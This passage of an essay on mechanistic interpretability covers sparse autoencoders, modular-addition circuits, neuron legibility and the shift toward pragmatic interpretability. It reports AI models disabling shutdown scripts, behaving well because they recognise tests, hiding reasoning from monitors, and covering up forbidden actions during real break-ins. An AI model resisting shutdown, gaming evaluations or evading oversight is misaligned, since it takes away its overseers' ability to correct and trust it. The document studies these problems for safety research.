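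Autoencoders of the same size can still learn different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting points. Only about 30 per cent of the features matched.

Williams and colleagues are right that these results about a tool look like failures only to someone who expects a single correct list. But the results don't show that all lists are equally good. One list can still be better than another because of how the rest of the network uses the activations. If later layers respond to red in the same way whatever the shape, the twenty-feature list shows this, while the hundred-feature list obscures it by splitting red across ten entries. If a later layer responds only to red squares, "red square" is a real part too. We can test which is the case by changing the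 colour and keeping the shape the same. Which breakdown is better depends on which effect we are explaining, as it did with the pigeon and the shades of red.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two explanations of how neural networks do modular addition are a good test case, because researchers once thought they described different procedures. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 11 + 4 = 3. Small networks learn it easily. Researchers usually choose a clock with a prime number of hours, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues used 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

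The networks place the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 11 is at 330 degrees and 4 is at 120. In the "clock" procedure, the network in effect adds the angles to get 450 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 90 degrees, the position of 3. In the "pizza" procedure, it finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 11 and 4, this midpoint lies in the direction of 45 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 90 degrees.

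The procedures differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a possible answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 + 8 and 0.26 for 11 + 4, although both sums come to 3. For 9 + 3, the midpoint is at the centre, so it has no direction and the method fails. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle where each step forward moves five hours round the dial instead of one, the factor for 11 + 4 rises to 0.97.

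Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which of the two procedures it learned, and that some networks used both or something more complicated. This seemed to show that even a simple task doesn't determine how a network will do it.

In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that all these networks carry out one more abstract procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, a few remainders identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each circle still gives a rough clue that rules out many answers, and a few circles together make one answer stand out. Haiku combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" for much the same reason. Their theory predicts that the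 number of clues a multilayer network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and their experiments matched this prediction.

So there may be one correct answer if we ask at the right level. "Several rough clues left only 3" explains why the network answers 3 rather than 4, in both clock and pizza networks. But it doesn't explain why a pizza network with few circles favours the right answer less strongly for some pairs than for others. Explaining that difference requires the midpoint. The two accounts are nested, like cells in a heart, and answer different questions.

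In a later paper from 2025, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treated all the neurons that belong to one circle as a group, compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that the two network designs use equivalent representations. If they are right, clock and pizza were not two procedures even at the finer level. Measurements could correct the earlier view only because that view was about something in the networks, which counts in the realist's favour.

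### Are the neurons the parts?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such cases. Cammarata had helped to discover some of them, and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, his new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

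Cammarata attributes superposition's reputation to faulty network designs and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the people who first studied it. He finds that 99 to 100 per cent of them do when the design includes later improvements and the size and training data stay the same. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car, but it didn't combine unrelated things in a single neuron.

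He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. Many apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

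There is a good reason to think neurons might be special that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own number alone. If the function replaces negatives with zero, two neurons with inputs 1 and −1 give 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply the function and then rotate the result back, we get 1 and −1. So rotating the axes changes what the neurons compute. But we could rotate the axes of the running list of numbers that carries information between layers, adjust the weights to match and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The network's design therefore singles out the neurons but not the individual entries in that list.

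Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes about the same distinction. She expects something like superposition in the running list, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because the interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, the natural parts differ between regions of the same network.

Two studies in November 2026 added measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text rarely has anything to do with a neuron's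 subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output, which is to make the word "John" more likely. When judged by output, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

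This makes the percentages weaker evidence for a single correct breakdown, because they depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata says his own figures vary with the threshold for weak activations and with whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. He thinks the reason two things share a neuron matters far more.

*Media Monitor* reports three researchers' doubts about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture, and that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*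 (testingthewaters, 2026) is a largely favourable reply to both Goodfire texts, but it points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these methods apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

The November results address part of Potts's complaint because they test the idea on language models, but they do much less to address Hilton's. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them work together, and Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

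The processor in the old games console had clear parts too, yet engineers explain it in terms of adders and registers. Networks that do modular addition are an even closer case. Most of their neurons respond to a single circle, which makes them about as easy to interpret as neurons get, but researchers who could interpret them still disagreed about whether the networks used one procedure or two.

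## Should explanations of models be judged by what they let people do?

Researchers who can't settle which breakdown of a network is correct can still ask which one is useful. The founders of mechanistic interpretability wanted more than usefulness. As testingthewaters recalls, Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared the field's task in 2021 to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Google DeepMind's interpretability team pursued a similar goal for several years, then announced in December 2025 that it had changed course.

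In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made towards completely reverse-engineering models. Most of their methods also struggled with the behaviour they now cared about most, which was large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

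The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers can't experiment on future models yet, so they choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. For this goal, they could try to make a current model that behaves differently under test stop doing so. Other proxy tasks include finding a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model, and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

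They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was putting the maths problems ahead of the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour by the model's instructions and tested that explanation by changing the prompt, without examining the model's activations. Researchers at Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change to the prompt.

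### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. The model might have been better behaved than earlier ones, or it might have recognised the tests and behaved well because of that. Anthropic's researchers investigated by steering the model, which means adding or subtracting a chosen pattern of activations while it runs:

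1. They gave the model a pair of prompts, one of which said that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the prompts in roughly these words.
2. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, which gave a direction v = h(test) − h(real).
3. They ran the alignment tests again, replacing the activations h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change.

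Nanda and colleagues report that with this change, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects of such changes both in "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits over several turns.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* says that Anthropic tried both features from sparse autoencoders and contrasting prompts. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that features for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years of work, did no better than the difference between two contrasting prompts.

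The jump from 0 to 8 per cent is evidence that recognising the tests had kept the score down. But subtracting the direction v might also make the model misbehave for some other reason, whether or not it had noticed a test. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility and think it unlikely. One check would be to subtract v in ordinary situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If it misbehaved there too, the 8 per cent would be partly an effect of the steering.

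Others disagree about how much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement came from recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained its low rate of deception. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thinks it was not the main cause, because the model also improved in tests it could not tell from real use. Both could be right, since a model can become both better behaved and better at spotting tests. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessors, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

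The steering result is a gain in understanding as well as an application of model internals, though Nanda and colleagues present it only as an application. The intervention supports the explanation that the model scored 0 per cent rather than 8 because it represented the situation as a test. This explanation is coarse. It leaves out how the model recognises a test and how that makes it behave better, but it was enough to show that the original score could not be taken at face value.

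### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which list candidate features for a network's activations. At first they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. They now think this was a mistake. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would let them do.

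The errors were large in practical terms. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction typically makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq also pointed out that the usual way of reporting the error hides this. Raising a model's prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements are the hardest to get.

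Proxy tasks gave clearer results. The team had predicted that a classifier using a few features from an autoencoder would keep working on unfamiliar kinds of text better than one using the activations directly, because they expected features people can interpret to be closer to what the classifier was supposed to detect. The prediction was mostly wrong. Classifiers that detect personal information were a partial exception, but even there the autoencoder version did worse when the text was only in English. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing chosen information from models.

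Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. They and related tools helped researchers find features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place, extract a model's hidden goal, and discover that models plan ahead. Nanda distinguishes these cases from those where researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, and simpler methods work better.

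So the same list of features can be more useful for one job than for another, but its accuracy doesn't depend on the job. If a feature for "known person" affects whether a model answers or says it doesn't know, it does so whether a researcher is exploring or building a classifier. The proxy tasks showed that a forecast about the tool was wrong, not that the features were inaccurate.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

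Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing models at different levels of abstraction.

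One reason is that people may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors will have to inspect them. Lindsey also cites the growing number of real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating these incidents often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and explaining that to the public. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's later behaviour, and it continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

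These uses need true explanations. A monitor that misreads activations will miss misbehaviour or raise false alarms, and investigators who name the wrong cause will recommend the wrong repair. When Anthropic revised its first account of how Claude models broke into real systems, it also changed the remedies.

Lindsey's team and Nanda's also differ over when to bring in practical tasks. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or behaviour, tries many tools until it understands what is happening, and uses an objective task mainly as a check at the end. Lindsey worries that relying on such tasks too early would hinder the research. Nanda's team also lets researchers follow their curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether the work has led to anything it can test.

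### The case for understanding first

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal in a reply to the DeepMind team. Gao compares practical methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Similarly, a model that is trying to deceive its testers might behave just like an honest one, and looking inside might be the only way to tell them apart.

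Gao also argues that AGI may be very different from current models, and that people who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working. The prompt that made Gemini accept a shutdown but failed with some Codex models is a small example.

Gao also argues that ambitious research has ways to measure progress. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by putting simulated activations into the model, as Tigges and colleagues later did with neurons. They can test a circuit by disabling everything outside it. No existing method scores above zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as their methods improve.

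In 2025 Gao and colleagues reported progress of this kind with small language models in which they forced most of the weights to be zero. With so few connections, the circuits were much easier to read. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit works in three steps:

1. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double.
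2. An attention operation uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The model writes the kind of mark that the copied signal indicates.

A well-known 2022 circuit for naming the person who receives something included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and left out many other parts of the network. Gao's team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also somewhat stricter, because they replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over all kinds of training text. An average over examples of the task could still carry information about the task.

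However, the researchers built these new models to be easy to read, so finding a simple circuit in one of them doesn't show that an ordinary model does the same job in the same way. Gao accepts that the method can't simply scale up to the largest models, and hopes that understanding a small model fully would help researchers learn how to approach a bigger one.

A critic replied that full understanding is out of reach because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant detail for each question doesn't fully solve this, since a perfect answer also requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, makes that harder to know. And if Gao wants only explanations more reliable than today's, it is unclear how that goal differs from the pragmatic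 one.

The critic seems right about complete understanding, but the comparison with a debugger doesn't require it, since programmers use debuggers without understanding every line of a program. The comparison does require a case where internal evidence can distinguish between explanations that behaviour can't. In the investigation of the break-ins, the most informative tests involved editing what the model read and rerunning it, while the tools that read its activations added only weak evidence. That is a reason to try simple methods first, at least for now, though it would be a weaker reason with a model that hid its reasoning well.

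A reader of the DeepMind post also objects that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by working back from their uses. The reader argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and that part of the field should do undirected research. But they think such research already takes up too much of the field because most researchers enjoy it. Practical questions have also led to fundamental discoveries. Sadi Carnot wanted to know how much work a steam engine could get from heat, and his answer became a foundation of thermodynamics.

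### Can a metric crowd out understanding?

Nanda and colleagues warn that doing well on a proxy task can stop meaning progress toward the real goal. This becomes more likely the more researchers optimise the proxy. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model explicitly thinks that it should lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and still miss more careful deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind approach, considers this problem the approach's main weakness.

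In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two aims of interpretability research: revealing something about a model and improving some measured result. A project can succeed at either without the other. Yogesh expects that researchers who pursue both will end up pursuing only the measured result, because it is easier to show. They will also have to do the extra work of using activations while competing against methods that don't. The projects that survive will then be those that beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from the projects.

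Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It uses a language model to translate activations into ordinary text, such as a statement that the model suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation. They also warn that the translator could make inferences and describe "structure that is not actually present". Yogesh concludes that the tool doesn't explain the model, because nobody can trace the explanation to its source. Yogesh also concludes that the tool may be unsafe as a monitor, because it can invent the thoughts it is meant to detect.

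The example doesn't quite support the complaint about metrics. A translator that reports thoughts the model didn't have is a bad monitor, and a well-designed proxy task would reveal that. Researchers could train a hidden goal into one of two copies of a model and count how often the translator reports the goal in each. A translator that reported it equally often in both would fail. The danger Yogesh describes is real if researchers test only copies that have the goal, because a translator that always reported a hidden goal would then get a perfect score.

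Even a translator that passed might be useful without being an explanation, like the blood test that shows whether a patient has recovered but not why. But researchers could use a reliable translation to work toward an explanation, by choosing which thoughts to suppress or change in their next experiment.

### What to fund and what makes an explanation good

Much of this dispute is about how researchers should spend their time and money. That depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, how likely a project is to succeed, how many people already work on it and what else they could work on. Nanda's team prefers work that should produce useful results within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Someone who expected AGI in fifty years could accept all of the team's evidence and still put more money into basic research.

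New findings can also change the answer. If Cammarata is right that networks' own neurons are legible, researchers can study a network without first training a second model to untangle it. Ambitious work would then take less work than Nanda's team assumed. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in this research. Such interest can determine which ideas get tested, but it doesn't affect how many functions a particular neuron has.

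Whether an explanation is good is a separate question from whether it is worth funding. The account of how small networks do modular addition is among the best explanations of a neural network, yet a funder worried about deception might not pay for another paper on it. A steering direction that stopped a model from lying would be very valuable even if nobody could explain why it worked. A method like Kinney's, which measures the value of information by the decisions it improves, is much better suited to choosing what to fund than to ranking explanations.

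One claim by Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind does concern how to judge explanations: researchers should assess even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, not by how closely a reconstruction matches the activations. But they count a prediction as a task. For example, if researchers think that a single direction in a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests, they can predict that removing the direction will make the model comply, then test this. Hempel and Woodward would both recognise this as an ordinary test of whether an explanation is true, so even a philosopher who thinks that an explanation's quality has nothing to do with anyone's purposes could adopt the whole procedure.

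### From one direction to nearly everything

How much people need to know about a model depends on what they want to do with it, and steering it can require very little. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. Features that detect harm were interacting with a feature linked to refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

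The researchers didn't need to know how the model worked out the answers. They also left about nine of the 129 questions unexplained, which hardly matters to someone who wants to change what the model usually does.

What an explanation lets people do matters a great deal to someone who wants to be sure that a model never does something. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically on a fraction p of inputs. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, testers need this chance to be at most 0.05, which requires about 3/p tests without a failure. A rate of one in a billion would require about three billion tests. Even then, the result is weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

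The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, hopes to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure. Winer (2026) sets out the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would monitor training to detect each new piece of structure as the model acquires it, and use what they found to improve a program that estimates the model's behaviour from its internal workings. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the program would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and further training would reduce that probability.

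A simplified case shows both the appeal and the difficulty of judging explanations by what they let people do. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in 30,000. In a million tests, each condition will occur about 33 times, but the two will almost certainly never occur together. Someone who knows that both conditions are necessary and that they are independent can still multiply the two rates and estimate that they coincide on about one input in 900 million.

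If the network also has a rare feature that switches on both conditions together on one input in ten million, the true rate is about ninety times the estimate, and a million tests would still have a 90 per cent chance of missing the feature. To trust the estimate, researchers have to know that the network contains no such feature, so they have to examine even the parts that usually make no difference. The resulting account would be far longer than one needed for steering, but people wouldn't need to be able to read it, because a program would use it to compute a number.

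The details of the rare feature are irrelevant to "Why does the model usually refuse?" because that question is about typical inputs. They are relevant to "Does it ever do this?", which covers every input the model might receive.

### Users, doctors and regulators

Carlos Zednik proposed in 2021 that different groups ask different kinds of questions about AI systems, and he used Marr's levels to sort the questions. Someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system wants to know why, meaning which facts about them led to the refusal. A developer who has to correct a mistake needs to know how the system works and where to change it, so a map of the network would help the developer but not the applicant.

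Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson went further in 2022 with a framework they call explanatory pragmatism. They hold that explaining something means helping an audience understand it, and that understanding it means being able to draw the inferences that matter for one's purposes. They applied this to a system that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. A doctor advising such a patient's family might need to know whether the patient resembles those the system learned from. An engineer comparing two versions of the system might need to know which parts of a brain scan it relies on.

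Courts have begun to face the same problem. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a 10-euro-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right. It may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of what-if information that Woodward's theory requires. If a company says the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

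The customer and the regulator can therefore receive very different accounts of the same decision. Lewis would say that both accounts are parts of the same explanatory information, and that the customer gets a short part because a longer one would not help. Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, the formula does not explain the decision to the customer at all. Under either view, a company still cannot give a convenient but inaccurate account, because the court required the principles that the system actually applied.

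An explanation that is easy to follow may still be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 when adding two numbers would satisfy most users, but it would mislead a regulator who had asked how the model reached its answer.
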